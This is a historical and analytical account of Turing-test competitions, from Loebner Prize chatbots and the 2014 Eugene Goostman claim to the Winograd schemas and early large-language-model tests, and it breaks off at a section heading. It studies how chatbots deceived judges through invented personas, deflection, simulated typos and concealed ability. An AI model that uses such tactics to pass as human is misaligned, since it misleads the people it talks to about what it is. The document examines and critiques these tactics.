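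1. It searched for keywords and for a prepared reply that it had not already used.
2. It checked for common ways of catching programs out, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered these with a joke.
3. It generated a new sentence and used it if the sentence met certain criteria, such as containing at least two keywords.
4. It put part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of ready-made frames.

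After replying, HeX sometimes changed the subject to one for which it had more replies. If the judge typed nothing, it told a joke. If every other method failed, it accused the judge of bad grammar, and when it ran out of complaints, it printed whatever the sentence generator produced.

The generator was another of Hutchens's programs, MegaHAL, which he also entered separately for fun. It counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a body of text. To write a sentence, it took a pair, chose the next word according to those counts, and repeated the process with the latest two words. Its sentences tended to start well and then wander. Large language models also write one piece of text at a time, but they take far more of the preceding text into account.

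The 1998 version, which Hutchens describes in *how megahal works*, built each sentence outwards from one of the user's keywords and produced hundreds of candidate replies a second. It chose the one whose keywords were most surprising in their positions. It measured surprise as −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability the program had assigned to the word at that point, so a word with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 and one with a probability of 1/64 scores 6. This rule favoured original replies whether or not they made sense.

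Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky stored everything its users said and looked for the most suitable line to reuse, according to a description quoted in Grand Text Auto's *Jabberwacky* (2004). It had no handwritten replies. It came third in 2003 and won in 2005 and 2006. Carpenter's later program Cleverbot had 45 million stored lines by 2010, according to skwilcox's account of that year's contest, *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge*. One reader replied that Cleverbot had once told him his answer was exactly what a computer would say, after it asked him to define a computer and he pasted in a definition from Wikipedia.

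The remark sounds human because a person probably typed it earlier. Reusing people's lines saved Carpenter from inventing a natural style. But lines from thousands of people don't describe a single life, so a judge who asked several personal questions could expect contradictions.

### Deflection

Wallace compared ALICE's replies to the "sports talk" that got him through his teens in America with no interest in sport. If someone asked whether he had seen last night's game, he said, "No, who won?" If they asked who he wanted to win the Super Bowl, he said the team that scored the most points. People normally have to understand a question before they can ask a sensible one back, so a judge may assume that the program has understood too.

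When Julia could not interpret a request, it sometimes asked the user to repeat it, saying that it had "scrolled off my screen". Text scrolled off people's screens too, so the program's failure to understand looked like a problem with the equipment. When Foner kept asking what sex it was, Julia answered "Can't you tell?" and "Don't you know?" before saying that it was female. The program chose its answers more or less at random, but the sequence reads like teasing.

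Thom Whalen, a Canadian programmer who won in 1994 and lost in 1995, found that judges disliked the answer "I don't know" and were more comfortable with an irrelevant remark. Hutchens, who reports this finding, designed HeX with it in mind. The preference is strange, since people often don't know things. Perhaps an irrelevant remark gave judges something to interpret, so they considered more than the program's failure to answer.

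### Prepared subjects and life stories

Julia's official topic in 1991 was small talk, which can cover any subject. Mauldin changed it to hockey in 1992, and Julia often talked about hockey when it had nothing else to say. When Foner asked what it was carrying, it replied that it followed the Pittsburgh Penguins. The contest confined each witness to one topic, so a judge could take such a reply as an attempt to obey the rules. People who met Julia elsewhere soon recognised the habit.

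Mauldin also had to give Julia a plausible past. Outside the contests, Julia was a helpful character in online text games, where it told players its true age. In 1991, it truthfully told a judge that it was 1 year and 10 months old. Mauldin then added a "contest mode" that changed an age of 2 years and 6 months to 21 years and 6 months.

Whalen used a life story much more thoroughly. His winning program of 1994 matched questions with prepared answers on a single subject. Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* directs readers to that year's winner online, under the menu heading "Sex Expert". When the 1995 contest dropped the topic rule, Whalen could no longer rely on a single subject, so he invented a character with little to talk about. The character was a university cleaner who read no books or newspapers because he was barely literate, and missed prime-time television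 because he worked nights.

The cleaner also expected to lose his job because his boss thought he had stolen a radio from a laboratory. Whalen hoped this problem would make judges curious and lead them to ask the questions he had prepared for. One judge asked about the job and the boss, but got good answers only when the wording suited the program. The program replied "What do you mean?" when asked where he did his cleaning and "What?" when asked whose office he cleaned. When the judge asked where he worked, it named the university and the building.

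In the same conversation, the cleaner said he felt sick, and the judge asked whether he was taking Pepto, a stomach medicine. He replied that he had never stolen anything in his life, apparently because the program mistook "taking" for an accusation of theft. A judge could have attributed this reply to a guilty conscience, and it did bring the conversation back to the radio.

The judges agreed that Whalen's program had the clearest personality, but they did not count this as evidence of intelligence. They also preferred their own topics to the ones it offered. Weintraub's PC Therapist won instead. When a judge asked who Muddy Waters was, it advised drinking only water and walking everywhere to live longer than one wanted to. Whalen blamed his defeat on his refusal to use such non sequiturs. Given what he had noticed about "I don't know", his program's "Huh?" and "Beats me" probably also hurt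 its chances.

Hutchens saved work by basing HeX's persona on himself. The persona came from Perth and complained about the cold. He could keep its answers consistent by writing what he would have said, without having to remember an invented biography.

### Jokes and insults

Hutchens got the idea of giving HeX emotions from an article by Charles Platt, whose rudeness had made him the most convincing human witness of 1994. When a user asked HeX what it did for a living, it replied that it knew but wouldn't tell. When the user asked why, it asked whether there had to be a reason. These replies give no details about a job, so Hutchens didn't have to supply any. They work because people expect a computer to be obliging and don't expect it to take offence.

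Trading insults also requires very little memory, because a program can respond to the last insult alone, without seeming to follow the other person's story as a sympathetic listener must. Gizmodo's list of chatbot tricks points out that fights don't need consistency, since each angry reply provokes the next. Humphrys added aggression and profanity to an ELIZA program, though not for a contest.

Some of the jokes were good. A Time journalist let his young daughters talk to Julia, and one of them typed something unprintable. Julia replied, "You eat with that mouth?" The girls were convinced that a person was typing. They were not judges, but their reaction shows that one well-placed retort can make a program seem human, even if the program only had to recognise a rude word to produce it.

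### Typing speed and mistakes

Hutchens gave HeX a simulated typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors, because judges in 1996 could see each message as the witness typed it. He resented the work and thought the display broke Turing's rule that judges should have only the words to go on. An earlier entrant had made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions in a session.

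Without such delays, a program's speed could draw questions, as Julia's did online. In July 1992 a player Mauldin calls Barry spent 13 days trying to seduce Julia, and he asked four times how it answered so fast. It replied "So?" the first time, apologised the next two times that its map wasn't working, and said the last time that it had PMS. He then asked other players how Julia could type so quickly. The speed bothered him more than most of the replies did, but he kept coming back.

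Foner also caught Julia in a mistake that no person would make. He asked it to add 2147483648 to itself, and it answered 0. The correct answer is 2³², which is 1 too large for a 32-bit number, so the program's total went back to zero. Turing had warned about this unsuitable kind of mistake. ALICE answered arithmetic questions more like a person, with wild guesses. Wallace also copied Turing's specimen answer about the sonnet word for word into ALICE's rules.

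### Joking about being a robot

Fred Roberts's Elbot, the winner in 2008, played a sarcastic robot rather than an ordinary person. When a judge asked how it was going, it complained that it had poured milk instead of oil over its breakfast, which had then rusted. Judges expected a program to hide that it was a machine, so a witness who joked about being one could seem like a person enjoying the game. The character also made odd replies less suspicious, because they could be part of the joke. Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges.

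Julia had used similar lines. It once asked Barry if it had convinced him yet that it was a computer. A human witness in a contest might well say that, but the joke works only if the judge thinks both sides know about the contest.

ALICE answered honestly that it was a machine. Wallace thought this might still leave some doubt, because the man in Turing's original game lies and could also claim to be a machine. The argument doesn't work well for the Loebner contests, where the human witnesses were trying to seem human. This objection appears in a note in Wallace's draft.

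### Judges who could press the programs

Letting judges choose any topic hurt Whalen's approach most. All the judges in 1995 worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists, and Hutchens reports that the programs did much worse than in earlier years. The judges' expertise may have mattered as much as the new rule. But the rule removed the excuse that had let Julia stick to hockey, and it made a prepared life story much easier for judges to avoid.

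Follow-up questions exposed programs that remembered only the last remark. Robby Garner's FRED, another entry in 1995, told a judge that Nine Inch Nails had appeared in *Star Trek*. The judge asked which episode, and FRED couldn't remember. The judge then asked which *Star Trek* series it was, and FRED replied, "No, he was a pirate." Each answer made some sense as a response to a few words in the question, but the answers did not fit together. As a shorter test, a reader of skwilcox's post suggested asking a program whether it was vegetarian and then how it liked its beef.

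Hutchens concluded from old transcripts that the biggest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word, so HeX kept track of the replies it had used. This helped when a judge asked the same question twice, but HeX had a limited supply of replies, and each new one still avoided the question. A person who hears a question for the fifth time can answer it or explain why they won't.

Bruce Wilcox's Suzette faced an especially stubborn judge in 2010. Each judge had 25 minutes with a program and a person, and all the judges came from engineering or computer science. In the third round, the judge asked Suzette who it would vote for as governor of California, then asked it to name any candidate, and repeated the question until almost the end of the round. Suzette was prepared for repetition, and its replies became irritated, then angry, then bored, as a person's might. It threatened to hang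 up but never named a candidate.

Suzette should have lost badly by the ordinary standards of a test, but the human witness in that round was vague and confusing, and the judge voted for Suzette. No other program won a vote from any judge, so this vote decided the contest. The result is little evidence of how well Suzette understood elections, since almost any person who could name a candidate would have beaten it. skwilcox concedes that the judge may have confused himself.

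| Program | Judges fooled | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Julia, 1991 | 0 of 10 | one topic, with all eight witnesses ranked |
| ALICE, 2001 | 1 of 10 | about 15 minutes, with all witnesses ranked |
| Elbot, 2008 | 3 of 12 | 5 minutes for a program and a person together |
| Suzette, 2010 | 1 of 4 | 25 minutes for a program and a person together |

The figure for ALICE means that one judge ranked it above one of the two people. The headline of de Aenlle's report, *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (2001), was therefore close to the truth. Elbot and Suzette both reached 25%, but one different vote would have changed Suzette's figure to 0% or 50%. The vote counts are too small to show that one trick worked better than another.

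Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, which won five times between 2013 and 2019, could answer some trick questions. Worswick built it on ALICE's free rules and added many of his own, as well as a store of facts about objects. If a user asked whether one could eat a house, the program looked up what houses are made of, found brick and answered no. Julia had accepted the cake with glass shards because it had no such facts to look up. Mitsuku's method used the meaning of a word to reach an answer, but it worked only for properties that Worswick had entered and questions that matched his patterns.

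### The programmers' defence

Wallace's main defence was that people do what ALICE did. Politicians hear the word "school" and recite a prepared statement on education. Professors know which questions students will ask and say that any others are outside their area. At parties, people half listen and nod. Wallace concluded that people are, for the most part, "not really intelligent", and that ALICE passed the Turing test for some people some of the time.

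He was right about the behaviour, and judges who treat every joke or evasion as a sign of a machine will misjudge people. But the young Wallace could have stopped using "sports talk" whenever he liked, or admitted to a friend who pressed him that he hated sport and explained why. ALICE could do neither. A judge therefore learns very little from one evasion, but has strong evidence of a machine when a witness can do nothing else under pressure.

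Keeping up a conversation is a skill too. According to a Game Developer article on chatbot design, people take turns, stay with a topic while they go deeper into it, wander off and sometimes come back. Replies also have to be appropriate, so someone asked about beetles should not say that summer is their favourite season. Wilcox grouped Suzette's rules by topic, which helped it stay on a subject. Programmers learned a good deal about the routine parts of conversation from writing the programs, and Hutchens thought the contest's most important contribution was to the psychology of conversation.

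The charge that none of this helped computers understand language better is still mostly right, and Hutchens provided some of the best evidence for it. He had said before the contest that if a month's work could beat the other entrants, something was wrong with the contest. Weintraub had spent five years on his program, and Garner had been writing such programs for fifteen. Hutchens's program, HeX, then won. He thought the entrants' programs were no more capable than those of thirty years earlier. He softened this view a little after entering a considerably stronger program in 1997. It came second, which he took as a sign that the other entries were gradually improving.

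Wallace replied to the academics that no rival approach had produced a better conversationalist. One rival, Doug Lenat, was building a program with common sense and thought little of the contest (Zimmer, 1992). He expected to have entered 10 million facts by 1994, after which the program would learn by reading and hold conversations, but it did not do so on that schedule. Wallace's point is therefore fair as a comparison of results at the time, but it does not show that adding more rules to ALICE would have led to understanding. It probably would not have, because unusual questions are so common.

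The contest could even discourage useful abilities, as Mauldin's work on Julia shows. In the online games, Julia explored more than 1,600 rooms, gave players directions and carried messages for people who were offline. Newcomers could ask for help in ordinary English, and Foner found that Julia's human manner made it more useful, even to people who knew it was a program. For the contest, Mauldin switched off some of these services because fast, accurate answers would have revealed that Julia was a program.

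## Eugene Goostman and the claim of 2014

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass the Turing test. The program played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, and ten of thirty judges failed to identify it as a machine. A year later the organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, published those ten conversations and the judges' verdicts, which support a weaker claim than the one announced.

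### The boy from Odessa

Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began Eugene Goostman in 2001. The program came second in several contests before winning one in 2012. It posed as a boy with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist, according to *Bot with boyish personality wins biggest Turing test* (Biever, 2012).

Veselov told Biever that a 13-year-old was "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". He was clearer in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), saying that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Judges expect an adult to know what gin is made of, but they can't be sure what a 13-year-old boy knows. His age also gave him a way to avoid questions about work. In a 2012 transcript, a program with Eugene's age and habits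 of speech answered "I'm too young to make money" when a judge asked what it wore to work.

Eugene's Odessa background excused his ignorance of Britain, where the judges were. When one judge mentioned a view over London, Eugene said he would love to see "their . . . (damn, what do they have . . . ) Oh yes – their Big-Ben!" The program could say very little about London, but the pause made this look like a foreigner's lapse of memory. But being Ukrainian was a disadvantage in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, because judges could expect a Ukrainian to have something to say about it. When one judge remarked that Odessa was in the news a lot, Eugene replied that he had "dropped out of news with all this competition".

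English was the boy's second language, which excused misunderstandings and odd grammar such as "Where do you came from, by the way?" When a judge asked about his favourite place, Eugene asked to hear the question again and said he was "bewildered a bit".

Eugene's cheekiness disguised his changes of subject. When a judge asked Eugene whether he was going anywhere afterwards, he said that his plans were secret and asked what the judge did for a living. In all ten published conversations he asked where the judge came from, and in seven he asked about the judge's job. Each judge met him only once, so none could notice that he asked everyone the same things.

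The program seems to have built at least some of its replies much as ELIZA did. A judge wrote, "I live in a prison of abstractions," and Eugene answered, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" It had apparently taken the word after "I live in" for a place name. Another judge told Eugene that she was very calm and asked, "are you?" Eugene's reply included "you are very calm . . . are mine", which looks like ELIZA's swapping of pronouns gone wrong. Either reply would be strong evidence of a machine if Eugene had been presented as an adult native speaker, but a Ukrainian boy might just have written bad English.

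### Bletchley Park, 2012

*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, describes 180 five-minute tests that their team ran at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth. The tests involved 30 judges, 25 hidden people and five programs. In 60 tests, the judge had a single witness. In another 60, the judge met a person and a program side by side. The remaining 60 were controls, in which both witnesses were people or both were programs.

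Eugene came first with 29% of verdicts, just short of the 30% that the organisers had taken from Turing's forecast. Shah (2014), *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, gives the exact figure as 29.17%, which fits 7 verdicts out of 24. If the five programs took equal shares, each also had 24 side-by-side tests, 12 against a person and 12 against another program. The 29% may therefore include tests in which there was no person to compare Eugene with. This is only an inference from the design, but it is a reason not to compare the 2012 and 2014 scores directly.

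The team wanted to know which format was harder for programs. Judges failed to identify the program in 7 of 30 tests (23%) when they questioned it alone, and in 8 of 60 (13%) when they questioned it alongside a person. Shah and colleagues conclude that the side-by-side test is harder. This is probably right, because the judge can compare two answers to the same question, but these counts are weak evidence. Two of the seven errors were verdicts of "unsure", and without them the rates are 17% and 13%. Judges in the side-by-side tests also had to split their five minutes between two witnesses, which may have helped the programs.

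Biever, who was one of the judges, asked others at the event whether Eugene had won because of his persona. Rollo Carpenter, whose Cleverbot reused lines from thousands of users, said that Veselov had created a person, "where Cleverbot is everybody". John Barnden, an artificial intelligence researcher and fellow judge, thought any definite personality was likely to persuade judges. But he warned against concluding that it had given Eugene his edge without comparing two versions of the program, one with the personality suppressed. The organisers did not make this comparison in 2014 either, so nobody knows how many of Eugene's votes were due to the persona.

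### The Royal Society, 2014

Press accounts of the second event disagree about who took part. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* mentions 25 hidden people, the number in 2012, and doesn't explain that the judges met the witnesses in pairs. Warwick and Shah (2015) give the correct number and explain the pairing in *Can machines think?*

The organisers held six sessions at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. Each session had five new judges and five new hidden people, for a total of 30 of each. Each judge played five games, one with each program. In each game, the judge's screen showed a program and a person side by side, and the judge had five minutes to question both. There were 150 games in all, or 300 conversations.

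The judges knew that each pair was one person and one machine, but the score sheet let them mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. A judge could therefore call both human, which Turing's 1950 game did not allow. Warwick and Shah gave a program a point whenever a judge did not call it a machine. Eugene got 10 points out of 30, Elbot 8, JFred 6, Ultra Hal 4 and Cleverbot 2.

The university announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and Shah repeated this in her blog post. The verdicts that she and Warwick later published do not match this claim.

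| Verdict on Eugene | Person called human | Person called machine | Unsure about the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Only six of the 30 judges called Eugene human, or 20%. The other four points came from judges who were unsure. In the same 30 games, the judges identified the person playing alongside Eugene as human 23 times, or 77%.

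Warwick and Shah call their rule strict because a looser one would have given Eugene a higher score. If judges had to identify both witnesses correctly to count as right, 13 of the 30 (43%) were wrong. But Warwick and Shah don't consider a stricter rule, under which the judge must take the machine for a person. Their reading of Turing's phrase is defensible, since a judge who can't decide has failed to make the right identification, but it doesn't justify the statement that a third of the judges were convinced.

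The table also gives a rough idea of how Eugene would have done in a normal three-party test, where judges must pick one witness as the human. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person, seven gave both the same verdict, and twenty rated the person higher. Eugene would then have won between 3 and 10 of the 30 games. If the ties split evenly, its win rate would have been 22%, compared with 50% if the judges had been guessing.

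### One vote over the line

The university required a program to be mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time. Nine verdicts out of 30 would have been exactly 30%, so a single verdict decided whether Eugene passed.

With so few games, the score is weak evidence of how often Eugene would fool judges in general. The 95% interval for 10 out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%, so true rates anywhere in this range are reasonably compatible with the result. Counting only the six judges who called Eugene human, the interval is about 10% to 37%. Had the team entered the 2012 program unchanged, and if it truly fooled 29% of judges, its score that year, it would have had about a 37% chance of fooling 10 or more out of 30. Veselov said he had improved the part of the program that managed the conversation. The program may well have been better, but the scores can't show that it was.

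Warwick and Shah also point to a steady improvement in the best program's score, from 25% in 2008 to 29% in 2012 and 33% in 2014, but the 2008 score belongs to a different program, Elbot. The scores are close and based on 12, 24 and 30 verdicts, so they could easily have come out in another order.

Some judges did not use the score sheet as expected. One called Eugene a machine but gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Another was unsure whether Eugene was a machine and also gave it 100, although the sheet asked for a mark only if the judge had decided it was one. When one vote separates a pass from a failure, a few judges who are confused about the form can change the result.

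### The objections

Shieber, who had criticised the first Loebner contest, replied to the announcement within two days in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He wrote that Turing's intended criterion was that a machine be indistinguishable from a human, and that Eugene performed about as poorly as many other chatbots. He is right about the criterion, since the 30% figure came from a forecast. Even by the organisers' numbers, two thirds of the judges identified Eugene as a machine.

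Warwick and Shah took Turing's forecast as a definition, writing that, "to put this more simply", a machine passes if judges are wrong more than 30% of the time after five minutes. Shah (2016) was more cautious in *Turing's Imitation Game*, and most of the critics could have agreed with her there. She described the result as arguably the first challenge overcome, but said that this depended on interpreting a single statement of Turing's in one way and ignoring what he said before and after it. She added that the machines he had envisaged did not yet exist.

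Calling Eugene a "supercomputer" further harmed the announcement. *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the version on Phys.org, credits the pass to "supercomputer Eugene Goostman". A supercomputer is a very powerful machine, whereas Eugene was a chatbot. The university later corrected its own page to say "computer programme". The mistake did not affect the score, but it suggested to readers that a great advance in computing had produced the result.

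Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, disputed the claim in several interviews, according to the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He told BuzzFeed that Eugene Goostman had not passed the test, and that saying otherwise trivialised Turing's thought experiment and devalued serious research.

Many critics objected to the persona. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) summarizes their complaint that the boy's age and nationality masked odd responses. Eugene repeated "PARRY's finesse", with a foreign boy in place of the paranoid patient.

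Warwick and Shah answer that a program needs some character to imitate human conversation, and that in most of the ten transcripts Eugene did not reveal the basis of his. The transcripts partly support this. Eugene gave his age in only one of them, and only one of the six judges who called him human marked him as a male teenager who was not a native speaker. Another thought he was an adult Englishman, or at least a native speaker, and sympathy for a child can't explain that judge's verdict. But the organisers had told the judges that the hidden people might include children and non-native speakers, so a judge could excuse a strange reply on either ground even if Eugene mentioned neither.

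The conversations were also short. In the ten published games, the judges sent Eugene four to nine messages each, and they spent many of these on the weather, greetings and answers to his questions. Few pressed him. One who did asked for his favourite film with the actor Jim Carrey, and Eugene replied that Carrey was a robot. The judge joked back and later marked both witnesses as human. A judge from the 2012 event wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that a machine ought to be able to handle any amount of questioning, and that the five-minute limit was presumably arbitrary but necessary.

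Warwick and Shah reply that five minutes was Turing's own figure. In *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (2016), they add that more than five minutes would be too long for the technology of the day, and that programs were a long way from keeping up the pretence for 30 minutes or more. Limiting the test to suit the technology makes sense if the aim is to compare programs that would all fail a longer test, but it is a poor reason for announcing that one of them has passed.

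### A conversation with Scott Aaronson

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried an online version of Eugene and published the conversation on his blog on 9 June 2014. He asked questions that a child could answer. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Eugene said that it couldn't make a choice right now and had forgotten to ask where Aaronson was from. It guessed that a camel had between two and four legs, perhaps three, and said that a millipede had two.

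The persona can't excuse these answers, since a boy from Odessa knows that mountains are bigger than boxes. A judge who got one such answer might think the teenager was being silly, but after three in a row it is much easier to believe that the witness doesn't know.

Warwick and Shah dismiss such conversations as "neither here nor there". They argue that an online version may have little to do with the program in the contest, and that the program was meant to fool the judges on the day, not a journalist or a reader. The versions may have differed, but they had something in common, because Eugene's reply about the shoebox ended with a question that appeared, in almost the same words, in its conversations with four of the London judges. And the fact that the judges didn't ask about shoeboxes doesn't show that the London version could have answered.

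The criticism therefore depends partly on who the judges were. Turing had said in 1952 that the jury should not be experts on machines, and Warwick and Shah followed his advice. Their panel was better educated than average and included three university professors and a Fellow of the Royal Society. One of the judges who called Eugene human was an expert in robotics. Expertise in a related field evidently did not help that judge, though knowing how chatbots fail probably would have. Warwick and Shah themselves think that no program of the time could have fooled 30% of a jury of twelve computer scientists or other experts.

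Veselov claimed less than the university did. Warwick said in the press release that the milestone would go down in history as one of the most exciting. Veselov said he hoped the result would boost interest in artificial intelligence and chatbots, and that the team planned to make Eugene smarter. He and Demchenko had earlier written a book chapter about their work, *Who Fools Whom?*, whose subtitle contains the phrases "great mystification" and "making fools of human beings". They presented Eugene as a feat of deception, and the transcripts support that description.

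### People taken for machines

Warwick and Shah put more effort than most organisers into studying the judges' mistakes, including mistakes about people. They call it the "confederate effect" when a judge mistakes a hidden person for a machine, and their paper *Human misidentification in Turing tests* examines cases from 2012.

In one of the 2014 transcripts, a judge asked a woman how many left hands she had. She replied, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" She added that she found scent exciting and refreshing, and asked whether it made the judge feel anything. The judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah suspect that her joke led to the verdict, because they had noticed before that judges tend to associate humour with machines. This is odd, since they also list humour among the tactics that helped programs. A joke probably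 counts for or against a witness depending on what the judge already suspects.

Other people did worse with judges because they were dull or slow. One judge called a man a machine after he answered only two of the judge's three messages about the imitation game, in short sentences, while Eugene answered four and asked about the judge's life. The hidden people had to type their replies and often took half a minute or more, whereas Eugene usually answered within ten seconds. Judges therefore tended to talk longer with the program, and Warwick and Shah repeatedly describe Eugene's side of the conversation as richer.

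The organisers had asked the hidden people to be themselves without giving away who they were, and offered no payment or other incentive. This made the people weaker opponents than Brian Christian had been in 2009, when he prepared to say as much as he could in five minutes. The hidden people had to hold back personal details, which are the hardest things for a program to invent consistently. Eugene's success therefore depended partly on how little the judges learned about the person on the other half of the screen.

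*Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests* (2013), by Warwick, Shah and the philosopher James Moor, draws attention to how subjective it is to attribute intelligence to another mind. That is a fair conclusion from these cases, but it also weakens the 2014 claim, because a score that depends so heavily on the judge and the human witness is not a stable property of the program.

### Machines that said nothing

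The most awkward result for Warwick and Shah's scoring rule, which gave a program a point when a judge was unsure, came from their own work. On 7 June 2014, a technical fault made Cleverbot send blank replies for an entire game. The judge sent six messages, including "silence is golden", and then gave a verdict of unsure, so Cleverbot got a point. The answer should have been obvious, because the judge had correctly identified the person on the other half of the screen and knew that each pair contained one machine. No judge called Cleverbot human during the event, so both of its points out of 30 came from unsure verdicts.

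Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the fifth amendment in Turing's imitation game*, found a more extreme case in the Reading tests of 2008. A program called Brother Jerome also failed to respond properly, and judges marked it "unsure" in four of its twelve games, or 33%, the same score Eugene later got. Warwick and Shah say it would be churlish to suggest that Brother Jerome had passed the Turing test, but that on a rigorous reading of the rule it had.

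They conclude that silence exposes a serious flaw in Turing's test, since by this logic rocks can think. Weizenbaum had made a similar joke about PARRY with his typewriter that did nothing. But the flaw comes mainly from letting judges answer "unsure" and counting that answer as a point for the machine. If judges had to pick which witness was human, a silent machine paired with a person who talked normally would lose nearly every time.

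Warwick and Shah reject the idea of treating long silences as void because they think researchers should not throw away results they dislike. They could have kept every result and reported the unsure verdicts separately. Brother Jerome would then have scored nothing on those four games, and Eugene would have scored 20%.

### Questions that leave no room to dodge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had already proposed a test designed to make Eugene's tactics useless. He thought Turing's format relied too much on deception, because a program in free conversation can get by on jokes, changes of subject and questions of its own. In 2012 he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described the test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, named after Terry Winograd, whose work in the early 1970s supplied the first example.

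A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences with a question that has a different answer for each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. When "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

1. The sentence mentions two things, and a pronoun could grammatically refer to either of them.
2. The question asks which of the two it refers to, and the program must choose.
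3. Replacing one word with another reverses the correct answer, so the structure of the sentence doesn't give it away.
4. People find the answer easily, but a program can't find it just by looking up which words commonly occur together.

People solve the example because they know that an object has to be smaller than its container. A program doesn't need a persona, and a joke about Chernobyl counts as a wrong answer. The test also has no judge to charm and no human witness who might perform badly. Guessing gets 50% of the answers right, and anyone can check the score.

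The fourth condition is hard to meet. Levesque and colleagues give the example of women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, or because they were carcinogenic. Changing the word changes what "they" refers to, but only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can answer without understanding why the women stopped. Good schemas took care to write, and the early collections contained only a few hundred.

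In July 2014, the month after the Royal Society event, the speech-technology company Nuance announced a contest based on the schemas, with a $25,000 prize. The contest took place in New York in July 2016. The best program answered 58% of the 60 first-round questions correctly, short of the 90% required to advance, so the organisers never used the second round. They cancelled the next contest, planned for 2018, because too few teams wanted to enter.

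Language models then solved the problem within about a year. By 2019, systems built on models trained on large amounts of text had passed 90% on the standard collection, close to what people score. In a 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others accepted that programs had beaten the test, but not that this demonstrated the common-sense reasoning it was meant to measure. Other researchers had found that some of the schemas contained clues like the one in the pills example, which the people who wrote them had missed and which a model trained on enough text can use.

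## The first tests of large language models, 2023 to early 2025

The questions that earlier contest programs couldn't answer had shaped how they were designed. Eugene Goostman's developers, for example, needed an excuse for whatever the boy couldn't answer. By 2023, large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could reply fluently to almost any question, including whether a shoebox is bigger than Mount Everest. But companies had trained these models as assistants that gave helpful, polite and complete answers, avoided controversial opinions and said they were AI. A judge can easily spot such a witness because it spells perfectly, never loses patience and knows more about more subjects than any stranger in a chat room is likely to.

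A language model's persona therefore mostly hides what the model knows, whereas PARRY's paranoia and Eugene's age excused what those programs didn't know. Turing's witness had also hidden its ability when it paused for 30 seconds and then got a sum wrong. Writing a persona also became much easier. Whalen had to prepare answers to the questions he hoped judges would ask his cleaner character. A researcher could now describe a character in a paragraph of plain English, called a persona prompt, and the model would generate the character's replies.

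### Two minutes with a stranger

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game in which each player chatted with an unseen partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, report that over 1.5 million people played in the first month and had more than 10 million conversations. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time about people and 60% of the time about bots, so the bots passed as human 40% of the time.

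Jannai and colleagues compare players' overall accuracy of 68% with Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time. But overall accuracy depends on how often players met bots. The three percentages imply that this happened in about 38% of games, and with more bots accuracy would have fallen towards 60%. The two pass rates are more informative. Players called people human 73% of the time and bots 40% of the time, so even two minutes gave them a fair amount of evidence.

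The company wrote many personas and ran them on several models, including GPT-4 and its own Jurassic-2. One was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was witty and sassy, made spelling mistakes, never used capital letters, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. Another was Moses, who wanted the player to join him on his journey to the promised land and might send locusts if angered. Some bots left the chat if a player was offensive. The company also supplied bots with local news and weather, so that a lack of information about events after their training would not give them away.

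Players tended to treat bad spelling and rudeness as signs of a person. They recognised bots only 54.7% of the time in conversations where somebody commented on spelling, and they recognised vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time. Rude players were taken for people by 86.7% of their human partners, compared with 69.2% for very polite players. Players probably assumed that an AI assistant would be courteous, although one line in a prompt could make it rude.

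Too much knowledge sometimes gave a bot away. Players found they could switch to another language and get a sensible reply from a bot that claimed to speak only English. Players who asked for something assistants normally refuse, such as help with a crime, had a slightly better recognition rate, 64.9%. They may have been better judges anyway, so this figure doesn't show how well the tactic itself worked.

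The rules make the pass rates harder to interpret. Every player was both judge and witness, and many pretended to be bots for fun. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases people typed. When a bot wrote nonsense, some players concluded that it was a person badly imitating a bot. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise these unclear roles and the brevity of the chats, in which each side usually sent four or five messages. Messages were limited to 100 characters, so a judge had little chance to pursue a line of questioning.

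### Forty-five machine witnesses

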